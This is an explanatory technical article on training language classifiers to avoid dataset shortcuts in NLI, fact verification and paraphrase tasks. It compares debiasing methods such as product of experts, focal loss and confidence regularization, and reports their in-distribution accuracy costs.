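# Confidence regularization and the in-distribution cost of training models to avoid shortcuts

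## What are shortcuts in language data, and how are models trained to avoid them?

Confidence regularization is a method for training language classifiers to rely less on shortcuts while keeping their accuracy on ordinary test data. A shortcut, also called a dataset bias, is a surface feature of the input that predicts the label in one dataset but does not determine the right answer in general. Training or altering a model to rely less on a shortcut is called debiasing, which in this literature does not mean removing social prejudice. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) introduced confidence regularization when existing debiasing methods tended to lower accuracy on ordinary test data.

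### Natural language inference and the habits of crowd workers

Much of the work on shortcuts in text concerns natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical item. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral hypothesis is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The contradictory hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

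That item comes from SNLI, a dataset of about 549,000 training pairs whose premises are image captions. Its successor, MNLI, has about 393,000 pairs from a wider range of genres. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) describes workers mechanically negating the premise to save time when they had to contradict it. Words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" therefore became strong signs of contradiction. For a neutral hypothesis, workers often added a cause or a purpose, as with the woman's family above. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines illustrated entailment with a premise about two dogs in a field and a hypothesis about animals outdoors, and Gururangan and colleagues found "animal" and "outdoors" among the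 words most closely tied to entailment in the dataset.

To test how well these habits predict the label, they trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets it reached 54% and 52%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

Another shortcut is to predict entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. It works because workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that in MNLI's training set, every hypothesis word occurs in the premise in 2,158 pairs labeled entailment and only 261 pairs with a different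 label. Those 261 pairs are weak evidence against the shortcut, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a model can account for those 133 with a second shortcut based on negation.

These shortcuts don't make any single label wrong. A dog really is an animal, and "not" often does signal a contradiction. He and colleagues attribute the problem to the relation between feature and label. They divide an input into the shortcut features b(x) and everything else that bears on the answer. In the training data, the label y has probability p(y | b(x)) given the shortcut features. In data from another source, the same features may be just as common, but these probabilities are different. Deleting the features is a poor remedy because a sentence without its "not" loses part of its meaning.

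In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data collected in the same way as the training data, so the shortcut still works there. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. MNLI has a "matched" test set, with genres from the training data, and a "mismatched" one, with other genres. Both count as in-distribution here because they were collected by the same procedure as the training data.

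### Test sets in which the shortcut fails

McCoy and colleagues built the best known out-of-distribution test for NLI, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), around word overlap. It targets three versions of the shortcut, each narrower than the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
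- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical tree. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

HANS has 10,000 sentence pairs for each version, generated from ten templates. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the pairs. The other half are labeled non-entailment, which combines the neutral and contradiction labels. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%, and a model that scores 60% overall may be right on only 20% of the non-entailment pairs. McCoy and colleagues tested four models that did well on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model from Google that was then the state of the art. All four were nearly perfect on the entailment pairs but mostly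 scored below 10% on the rest. BERT did best on lexical overlap, but its accuracy was 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

The hard subset of MNLI tests how much models rely on clues in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues kept the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong and ran existing NLI models on them. The best of the three models they tried scored 77% on the full matched test set, 88% on the easy part and 64% on the hard part. The hard subset is a less clean test than HANS because a classifier's mistakes define it. Removing the contradictions that contain "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in examples with the other two labels, which is a new pattern.

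Fact verification has a similar problem. In the FEVER dataset, a model must decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or gives too little information. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) gave BERT the claims without the evidence, and it still reached 61.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. Phrases like "did not" often predicted the label, since 83% of their occurrences in the training claims were in claims labeled "refutes".

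Their remedy, FEVER-Symmetric, is a test set that pairs each claim with both supporting and refuting evidence. For example, one original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and its evidence supports it. The researchers wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence, both of which describe him as American. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Because every claim now appears once with each of the two labels, a model given only the claim can do no better than chance. The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 original ones. BERT scored 86.2% on the ordinary development data for these two labels and 58.3% on the new pairs. Utama and colleagues use two versions of this test set.

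Paraphrase identification is the third task in Utama and colleagues' experiments. It uses Quora Question Pairs (QQP), some 400,000 pairs of real questions from the website Quora, each labeled as duplicate or not. Very few of these pairs use the same words to ask different things, so training on them does little to teach a model to use word order. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) added pairs that differ in this way, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". For the Quora part of PAWS, Zhang and colleagues swapped words within real questions, used a language model to filter out unnatural results, and had five people judge each pair. After training on QQP, BERT scored above 90% on QQP but 33% on PAWS. Only about 31% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a rule that labels every pair a duplicate. Labeling every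 pair a non-duplicate would score 69%, which is a good reason to report accuracy on duplicates and non-duplicates separately, as Utama and colleagues do. The development set is also small, at 677 pairs.

All of these results come from studies published in 2018 and 2019, which tested BERT or older models. The first experiments on confidence regularization also used BERT, in its smaller "base" size. The scores are out of date as measures of what language models can do, but researchers still use the experimental setting. For example, *UNMASK* (2026), which is about discovering shortcuts in text classifiers, includes a comparison on BERT-base with MNLI and HANS.

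Shortcuts also persist in newer systems. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on newly written NLI items that could not have been in their training data. Some items imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues. With every noun deleted, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the others, and all eight did better on the MNLI-style items. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed "not" and "never", all seven models tested did better on the other items. The test sets were small (168 items in one style, 148 in the other), and most items had a single human annotator. The models scored 93–98% on intact items without the clues, so they can draw the inferences without them. The result is evidence that the clues still help current models when other information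 is missing, which is a weaker criticism than the one made of BERT.

### The bias-only model and four ways to use it

Collecting new data without shortcuts is expensive, and in 2019 several groups looked for ways to train on the old data more carefully. Their methods all use a bias-only model, a deliberately limited classifier that is given only the shortcut features. For the hypothesis clues in NLI, it is given the hypothesis without the premise, and for FEVER, the claim without the evidence. For word overlap, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used a linear classifier with a few features, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. Choosing these features requires knowing the shortcut beforehand, so these methods apply only to known shortcuts.

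The bias-only model gives each label j a probability b(j). The bias weight, β, is the probability it gives to a training example's correct label, y. A high β marks a biased example, whose label is easy to predict from the shortcut alone. But the mark is imperfect, because a bias-only model can pick up real information about meaning too. He et al. also tried one that sees all the words of both sentences but not their order. It reached 66% on MNLI, and they point out that part of such a score reflects this information.

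The main model takes the full input and assigns each label j a probability p(j). Ordinary training minimises the loss −log p(y). The debiasing methods modify this loss using b or β. After training, the bias-only model is discarded and the main model predicts alone.

**Product of experts.** The two outputs are multiplied label by label and rescaled to sum to one, and the loss applies to the result:

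q(j) = p(j) · b(j) / Σₖ p(k) · b(k),  loss = −log q(y)

Suppose the main model is undecided among three labels, so its ordinary loss is 1.10. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the loss drops to 0.22 and the main model has little left to learn from the example. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30. When the bias-only model has no preference, training proceeds as usual. Clark and colleagues justify multiplying the two models' probabilities by assuming that, once the label is fixed, the shortcut features are independent of the rest of the input. He and colleagues reached the same formula by having the main model fit whatever the bias-only model leaves unexplained. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trained both models at once instead of in two stages.

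**Learned-mixin.** The independence assumption often fails. In a synthetic test by Clark and colleagues, the main model could tell when the bias-only model was unreliable, and under the plain product it learned to cancel the shortcut by leaning against it. So they let the main model set the strength of the bias-only model for each input x:

q(j) ∝ p(j) · b(j)^g(x),  g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h))

Here h is the main model's last hidden layer and w is a vector learned in training. With g = 1 this is the plain product, and with g = 0 the bias-only model has no influence. Training sometimes drives g towards zero, and the main model then absorbs the shortcut after all. Against this, Clark and colleagues add an entropy penalty to the loss:

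R = λ · H(b^g),  H(z) = −Σⱼ z(j) log z(j)

with b^g rescaled to sum to one. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely, so the penalty forces the bias-only part to keep a clear preference. On a question-answering task the average g rose from 0.13 to 5.16. The strength λ needs tuning, and lacking a suitable development set they tuned it on the test set, a caveat they state themselves.

**Reweighting.** Clark and colleagues also tried a simpler method as a baseline. It leaves the main model's output alone and multiplies the loss of each example:

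loss = −(1 − β) · log p(y)

An example with β = 0.9 counts a tenth as much as one with β = 0. Reweighting needs β to vary across examples. In another synthetic test, the planted clue ruled out one of the three labels, which left β near 0.5 for almost every example. The weights were nearly uniform, so reweighting helped much less than the product did.

**Debiased focal loss.** Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raise the same factor to a power:

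loss = −(1 − β)^γ · log p(y)

They set γ = 2 throughout, so an example with β = 0.9 keeps 1% of its weight and an example with β = 0.5 keeps 25%. Setting γ = 1 gives the reweighting formula, and γ = 0 gives ordinary training.

All four methods reduce what the main model can learn from examples that the shortcut already solves, and they usually reduce in-distribution accuracy somewhat. Confidence regularization instead keeps every example at full weight and uses the same β to adjust the target the model has to match, making it less certain as β rises.

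### Soft labels, distillation and calibration

A model can be trained toward an uncertain target with soft labels, which spread probability across classes, for example 0.90 on entailment, 0.08 on neutral and 0.02 on contradiction, instead of putting it all on one class as a hard label does. Soft labels usually come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a teacher model is trained in the normal way, and a student model then learns to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) developed this method to compress large models.

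The small probabilities carry information that the hard label lacks. In Hinton and colleagues' example, an image classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A student trained on both probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalises. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors with ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained on the soft labels of a larger teacher network, which made 67.

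A confident teacher's small probabilities can be too small to affect the student, so Hinton and colleagues soften them with a temperature T. If z(j) is the raw score that the network gives label j, then

probability of j = exp(z(j)/T) / Σₖ exp(z(k)/T)

At T = 1 this is the normal output. A higher T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 2, the soft label above becomes roughly 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The labels stay in the same order, but their probabilities become more even. Hinton and colleagues use the same temperature for all examples.

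A student can also have the same architecture as its teacher, which is called self-distillation. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained such students in *Born-Again Neural Networks* and found that they did better than their teachers on both image and language tasks. Confidence regularization is built on self-distillation, so any accuracy it preserves could come partly from the distillation itself, separately from how the method handles shortcuts.

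Softer targets also change how sure a model is of its answers, which calibration measures. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain the idea with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8: if the model is well calibrated, about 80 of them are right. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

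ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. On 80 of them its average confidence is 0.95 and 85% are correct, and on the other 20 its confidence is 0.60 and 60% are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE, which weights each gap by the bin's share of predictions, is 0.08. Underconfidence raises the ECE just as overconfidence does. The ECE also depends on the test data, so a model can be well calibrated in-distribution and badly calibrated elsewhere.

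Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its loss by becoming more certain of its answers. Utama and colleagues argue that if training keeps a model from becoming overconfident on biased examples, the model is less likely to use the simple clues in those examples as shortcuts.

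## How much in-distribution accuracy did debiasing cost?

BERT trained on MNLI mostly lost between zero and three points of in-distribution accuracy with the debiasing methods of 2019. Weaker models lost more with the same methods, over 20 points in the worst cases. Deleting the biased examples severely reduced accuracy even for BERT.

Each row of the table compares a debiased model with the same model trained normally in the same study. Comparing across studies is risky because normally trained BERT's accuracy on MNLI's matched development set ranged from 84.2% to 84.6% across studies, and debiasing sometimes lowered accuracy by less than that 0.4-point gap. The last column gives accuracy on the test set designed to detect reliance on the shortcut: HANS for word overlap, the hard subset of SNLI or MNLI for clues in the hypothesis, and FEVER-Symmetric for clues in the claim.

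| Study | Main model, data | Bias-only model sees | Method | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Change | Out-of-distribution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | word overlap | product of experts | 84.24 → 82.97 | −1.27 | 62.40 → 67.92 |
| Clark and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | word overlap | reweighting | 84.24 → 83.54 | −0.70 | 62.40 → 69.19 |
| Clark and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | word overlap | learned-mixin | 84.24 → 84.29 | +0.05 | 62.40 → 64.00 |
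| Clark and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | word overlap | learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 84.24 → 83.97 | −0.27 | 62.40 → 66.15 |
| He and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | hypothesis | product of experts | 84.5 → 84.3 | −0.2 | – |
| He and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | all words, unordered | product of experts | 84.5 → 82.1 | −2.4 | – |
| He and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | handcrafted features | product of experts | 84.5 → 81.7 | −2.8 | – |
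| He and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | hypothesis | deletion | 84.5 → 65.5 | −19.0 | – |
| He and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | handcrafted features | deletion | 84.5 → 51.7 | −32.8 | – |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | word overlap | product of experts | 84.51 → 84.19 | −0.32 | 61.88 → 66.31 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | word overlap | focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.51 → 83.95 | −0.56 | 61.88 → 69.26 |
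| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | word overlap | focal loss, γ = 3 | 84.51 → 82.76 | −1.75 | 61.88 → 71.95 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT, SNLI | hypothesis | focal loss, γ = 2 | 90.53 → 89.57 | −0.96 | 80.53 → 83.01 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | InferSent, SNLI | hypothesis | focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.24 → 73.54 | −10.70 | 68.91 → 73.05 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | InferSent, SNLI | hypothesis | product of experts | 84.24 → 80.35 | −3.89 | 68.91 → 73.69 |
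| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT, FEVER | claim | product of experts | 85.99 → 86.46 | +0.47 | 56.49 → 66.25 |
| Utama and colleagues | BERT, MNLI (test set) | word overlap | product of experts | 84.6 → 83.0 | −1.6 | 61.1 → 69.2 |
| Utama and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | hypothesis | product of experts | 84.3 → 83.5 | −0.8 | 76.8 → 79.8 |
| Utama and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | hypothesis | learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 84.3 → 80.5 | −3.8 | 76.8 → 79.2 |
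| Utama and colleagues | BERT, FEVER | claim | product of experts | 85.8 → 83.3 | −2.5 | 57.9 → 61.7 |
| Utama and colleagues | BERT, FEVER | claim | learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 85.8 → 83.1 | −2.7 | 57.9 → 60.4 |
| *UNMASK* | BERT, MNLI | automatically found features | product of experts | 84.61 → 83.72 | −0.89 | 52.41 → 63.84 |

### What BERT lost and gained

Clark and colleagues tested all their methods on BERT with one bias-only model, built from word-overlap features, and averaged the results over eight runs. The product of experts raised accuracy on HANS by 5.5 points and lowered it on MNLI by 1.3. Reweighting raised HANS accuracy by 6.8 points and lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.7. The learned-mixin did not lower MNLI accuracy, but it raised HANS accuracy by only 1.6 points, so BERT still relied heavily on the shortcut.

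Some of the damage hardly shows up in MNLI accuracy. On the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS that are true entailments, BERT's accuracy was 96.3% with normal training, 67.9% with reweighting and 53.7% with the product of experts. Both methods made BERT predict "non-entailment" more often, including where that was wrong. This change can barely affect MNLI accuracy, because the premise contains every hypothesis word in only about 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs. At the same rate, the matched development set would have about 60 such pairs out of 9,815.

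Debiasing did not reduce in-distribution accuracy on one question-answering task. Clark and colleagues removed every question about a place from the TriviaQA training data and then tested on the place questions. The product of experts raised accuracy on those questions from 41.2% to 44.4%, and accuracy on the ordinary development questions also rose, from 59.3% to 60.0%.

The crudest method is to delete biased examples. For comparison, He and colleagues removed every training example that the bias-only model classified correctly and trained on the rest. BERT's accuracy fell by 19 to 33 points on MNLI. On SNLI, with a bias-only model that was given all the words but not their order, BERT fell from 90.8% to 35.8%, slightly above the 34.2% it would have scored by always guessing the most common label. Two weaker models fell below that baseline, to 27.1% and 22.2%.

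A score below that level suggests that the models had learned the shortcut in reverse, as do the HANS results for BERT. He et al. report a separate F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for each HANS label. After the same kind of deletion on MNLI, BERT scored 5.4 for entailment and 66.4 for non-entailment on the lexical-overlap pairs, close to the 0 and 66.7 that a model would score by always answering "non-entailment".

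### Weaker models lost more

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues applied the same methods to BERT and to InferSent, an older model that encodes each sentence separately with a recurrent network and lacks BERT's pretraining. On SNLI, focal loss lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.0 point and InferSent's by 10.7. InferSent gained more on the hard subset, 4.1 points compared with 2.5, but lost much more accuracy for each point gained. The tradeoff was even worse on MNLI's matched set, where InferSent lost 9.2 points and gained 0.9 on the hard subset. The product of experts lowered InferSent's SNLI accuracy by less, 3.9 points, and raised its accuracy on the hard subset by 4.8.

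Clark and colleagues saw a smaller version of the same difference. Besides BERT, they trained a recurrent model that scored 78.7% on MNLI. The product of experts lowered its MNLI accuracy by 2.1 points, compared with 1.3 for BERT, and raised its HANS score by 3.1 points, compared with 5.5 for BERT.

The largest losses come from the two weaker models in He and colleagues' experiments. Decomposable Attention matches words between the two sentences and ignores their order. ESIM is a recurrent model that does use word order. When the bias-only model was an unordered bag of words, the product of experts lowered MNLI accuracy as follows:

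- **Decomposable Attention:** from 72.2% to 56.3%
- **ESIM:** from 78.1% to 68.8%
- **BERT:** from 84.5% to 82.1%

He and colleagues argue that a model's capacity limits what it can learn beyond the bias-only model. Decomposable Attention is itself close to a bag of words, so it could learn little else. That fits the MNLI results, where it lost more accuracy than ESIM. On SNLI, however, ESIM lost 25.7 points and Decomposable Attention 22.7, while BERT lost 6.1. ESIM's ability to use word order evidently did not protect it. Pretraining more likely explains BERT's smaller loss, though the models also differ in size and architecture.

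*UNMASK* also tested RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more thorough pretraining. After normal training, RoBERTa scored 74.48% on HANS, higher than any debiased BERT in the table, and the best debiasing method added another 4.08 points. Even when debiased with the product of experts, RoBERTa reached 87.25% on MNLI, well above normally trained BERT. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa was therefore a better way to get high accuracy on both datasets than debiasing BERT. But normally trained RoBERTa still relied on the shortcut, and was right on only 30% of the subsequence pairs labeled non-entailment.

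### Broader bias-only models raised the cost

He and colleagues kept BERT and the product of experts fixed and changed only the bias-only model. Debiasing tended to lower BERT's in-distribution accuracy more when the bias-only model could solve more of the task, because this left the main model less to learn. On MNLI, the hypothesis-only classifier reached 52.5% accuracy by itself, and debiasing against it lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.2 points. The drop was 2.4 points for the bag of words, which reached 66.1%, and 2.8 points for the classifier with handcrafted features, which reached 65.4%. On SNLI, the three bias-only models reached 61.8%, 81.2% and 76.7%, and the drops were 1.0, 6.1 and 4.3 points, in the same order.

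He and colleagues' handcrafted-feature classifier also received the summed embeddings of the words that the two sentences share and of the words found only in the hypothesis, so it had much of the information in a bag of words. Clark and colleagues' word-overlap classifier received only five numbers per pair, none of which identified a word. That may be why the product of experts lowered BERT's in-distribution accuracy by 1.3 points in Clark and colleagues' experiments and by 2.8 in He and colleagues'.

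A reading-comprehension experiment by Clark and colleagues isolates the effect of the bias-only model's breadth more cleanly. In SQuAD, a model answers questions about a passage, and an adversarial version adds a distractor sentence that closely resembles the question. The bias-only model picked out sentences that share words with the question. Its broad form used all words, and its narrow form ignored pronouns and numbers. With the narrow form, the learned-mixin with an entropy penalty lost 4.7 points on ordinary SQuAD and gained 9.3 on the adversarial questions. With the broad form, it did worse on both, losing 6.5 and gaining 5.8. But Clark and colleagues had an advantage in choosing the narrow features, because they knew that the distractors never repeat a pronoun or number from the question.

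Debiasing against several shortcuts can reduce in-distribution accuracy only slightly if each bias-only model is narrow. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues combined a hypothesis-only model and a word-overlap model in one product of experts. BERT's accuracy on MNLI's mismatched set fell from 84.53% to 84.39%, but rose by 1.1 points on the hard subset and 6.2 points on HANS.

### Tuning decided much of the rest

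With its exponent γ at the default of 2, focal loss lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 0.6 points and raised it on HANS by 7.4. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues then tried five values of γ and kept the best one for HANS, γ = 3. This raised HANS accuracy by another 2.7 points but lowered MNLI accuracy by another 1.2, a much worse trade-off than at the default. They tuned on HANS itself to match Clark and colleagues' procedure, but tuning only for out-of-distribution accuracy favours settings that lose more in-distribution accuracy.

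The entropy penalty is harder to set because its effect depends on the model and the bias being targeted. Clark and colleagues used a strength of 0.03 for both of their models on MNLI. At that setting, the learned-mixin lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.3 points and the recurrent model's by 4.2. Utama and colleagues had no suitable development set for tuning, so they kept 0.03 when they debiased BERT against clues in the hypothesis. This produced the fall in accuracy from 84.3% to 80.5%.

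That fall, though one of the most striking figures in the case against earlier methods, is a poor estimate of how much accuracy a model must lose to become robust. The plain product of experts used the same bias-only model, lost only 0.8 points and did slightly better on the hard subset, at 79.8% compared with 79.2%. Most of the learned-mixin's loss therefore brought no gain in robustness that this test could measure. The fall does show what can happen when someone uses the method without tuning data, as is normal.

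Some loss is unavoidable when a debiasing method works, and a synthetic test by Clark and colleagues gives an idea of how much. They added to each MNLI hypothesis a token that matched the correct label 80% of the time. Their recurrent model scored 86.5% on test data with the same token pattern and 69.4% when the token was random. With the learned-mixin and an entropy penalty, the two scores were 77.7% and 76.8%, so the model had almost stopped using the token, and its score on the first test set had dropped by 8.8 points. A model trained with random tokens scored 78.9%. By that standard, about 7.6 of the 8.8 points had come from the token itself, and the rest was a loss of ordinary skill.

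### A wider comparison from 2026

*UNMASK*, from August 2026, is the most recent comparison of these methods on BERT and MNLI. It used a large language model to propose surface patterns as small programs, then tested which patterns a classifier used. Nine patterns passed this test for BERT, including high word overlap and negation in the hypothesis. With three seeds per method, the product of experts lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by 0.9 points and raised its HANS accuracy by 11.4. A variant that also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label raised HANS accuracy the most, by 12.58 points, and stayed within 1.2 points of normal MNLI accuracy.

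These gains look larger than the earlier ones mainly because BERT started lower. Without debiasing, it scored 52.4% on HANS, about ten points below its score in the 2019 and 2020 studies. The best debiased score, 65.0%, is lower than the product-of-experts score in each of the three earlier studies that report HANS accuracy. The training settings were quite different, including a batch size of 1,024, but nobody has tested whether that explains the low starting score.

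Unlike the loss-based methods, LEACE finds the directions in the model's internal representation that encode the unwanted features and erases them. On BERT, this lowered MNLI accuracy by about 15 points and gave a HANS score of 57.3%. It also lowered accuracy on the true entailments in HANS to 72%, while every other method stayed above 97%. This supports He and colleagues' warning that the features are also part of the sentence's meaning.

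Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the network's final layer, on data that balances each pattern across the labels. It lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points without a matching gain in robustness. However, it was the best method on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the best-known shortcut is the mention of a religious, racial or other identity group. The usual measure is accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. Retraining the final layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The product of experts reached 66.0% on the worst group.

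RoBERTa's advantage disappeared on this task too. After normal training, its worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, three points below BERT's. Better pretraining helped with word overlap but did not make RoBERTa more robust in general.

### Disagreements between studies and between seeds

The results conflict most clearly on fact verification. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy by 0.5 points on ordinary FEVER data and by 9.8 on FEVER-Symmetric. Utama and colleagues measured a loss of 2.5 points on FEVER and a gain of 3.8 on FEVER-Symmetric. Both studies started from nearly the same BERT accuracy and gave the bias-only model only the claim. But Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained the bias-only model together with the main model, while Utama and colleagues trained it first, on pooled word embeddings. Either difference could matter, and neither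 study tests them separately.

Reweighting looks better in the second study. BERT lost only 0.3 points on FEVER when Utama and colleagues re-ran Schuster and colleagues' version, which weights examples by the phrases in the claim. That version matched the product of experts on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric and beat it by a point on the second. BERT also lost less accuracy on MNLI with reweighting than with the product of experts. The loss from the product of experts, which became the standard comparison, is therefore not a good estimate of the smallest loss achievable.

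Using a product of experts to counter the word-overlap shortcut lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by 0.3 points in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments and by 1.3 points in Clark and colleagues'. The HANS scores suggest a reason for the difference. On subsequence pairs labeled non-entailment, BERT reached 62.9% in Clark and colleagues' version but only 14.6% in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues'. The latter version kept BERT's accuracy on true entailments above 92% but left much more of the shortcut in place.

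The smallest losses in accuracy are within the variation between runs that differ only in random seed. Over five runs, Utama and colleagues found a standard deviation on MNLI's matched development set of 0.3 points for normally trained BERT and 0.4 for BERT trained with product of experts to avoid clues in the hypothesis. He and colleagues report a loss of 0.2 points for the same method and shortcut, which is about 20 examples and too small to distinguish from zero. The losses of 1.3 points in Clark and colleagues' eight-run average and 2.5 points on FEVER, where the standard deviations were 0.1 and 0.3, are too large to be due to chance.

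MNLI's official test scores call for more caution because each comes from a single model. The organisers limit submissions, so for each method Utama and colleagues submitted only the model with the median out-of-distribution score. When trained to avoid clues in the hypothesis, the product of experts scored 1.8 points below normal training on the matched test set but 0.8 points above it on the mismatched one. Averaged over five runs, it lost 0.8 points on the matched development set and 0.9 on the mismatched one. A single test score can evidently be off by a point or more, so the same caution applies to the 1.6-point loss from debiasing against word overlap.

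Out-of-distribution accuracy varies much more between runs. In Utama and colleagues' runs, the standard deviation on HANS was 1.1 points for normal training and 2.6 for the product of experts. In *UNMASK* it was above 4 for both versions of the product of experts, so the 1.2-point difference between them is too small to be meaningful. On lexical-overlap pairs labeled non-entailment, the same method scored 37%, 51% and 75% with three different seeds.

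## Why does accuracy fall when biased examples count for less?

He et al. give two reasons why debiased models lose in-distribution accuracy. First, debiasing assumes that the shortcut will stop predicting the label, so training no longer aims for the best accuracy on data like the training set. Second, biased examples influence the model less, as if the training set were smaller. Clark et al. made both points independently.

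Some of the accuracy lost to the changed objective is hard to avoid, but losing training signal is more wasteful, because a model can often solve a biased example without the shortcut. When a premise entails a hypothesis made from its own words, the pair still contains information about entailment. Clark and colleagues thought an ideal method would block the shortcut but still make the model solve such examples another way. They suspected this would require regulating how the model handles individual examples internally.

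### How the gradient shrinks

The main model gives each label j a raw score z(j), then converts the scores to probabilities p(j). Each training example pulls up the score of the correct label, y, and the strength of the pull is the negative of the derivative of the loss with respect to z(y). In ordinary training this is 1 − p(y), so the pull is strong when p(y) is low and weakens as p(y) approaches 1.

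The product-of-experts loss has three terms:

loss = −log p(y) − log b(y) + log Σₖ p(k) · b(k)

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second doesn't depend on the main model. The third is large when both models favour the same labels, so minimising it pushes the main model away from the bias-only model's predictions. With q(y) as the probability that the product gives the correct label, the pull is

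[1 − p(y)] − [q(y) − p(y)] = 1 − q(y)

As b(y) approaches 1, so does q(y), unless the main model gives the correct label zero probability. The pull on the correct label and the push on each wrong label j, which equals q(j), then shrink to zero, so the main model learns nothing from the example.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues derive the same gradient and say it vanishes when the bias-only model classifies the example correctly, but a correct classification alone does not make it vanish. If the bias-only model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct label and 0.3 to each of the other two, a main model that rates all three labels equally likely still gets a pull of 0.60, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training.

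Suppose the bias-only model gives the three labels probabilities b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the first label is correct, and the main model is undecided. The ordinary pull is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The product of experts has a pull of 1 − 0.8, or 0.20, because multiplying b by the main model's uniform distribution leaves b unchanged. Reweighting multiplies the ordinary pull by 1 − β = 0.2, giving 0.13, and focal loss with γ = 2 multiplies it by 0.04, giving 0.03.

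The table adds three more cases. In the last two rows, the bias-only model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.8. When the main model gives the correct label 0.8, it gives each other label 0.1.

| Bias-only model's probability for the correct label | Main model's probability for it | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Reweighting | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
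| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

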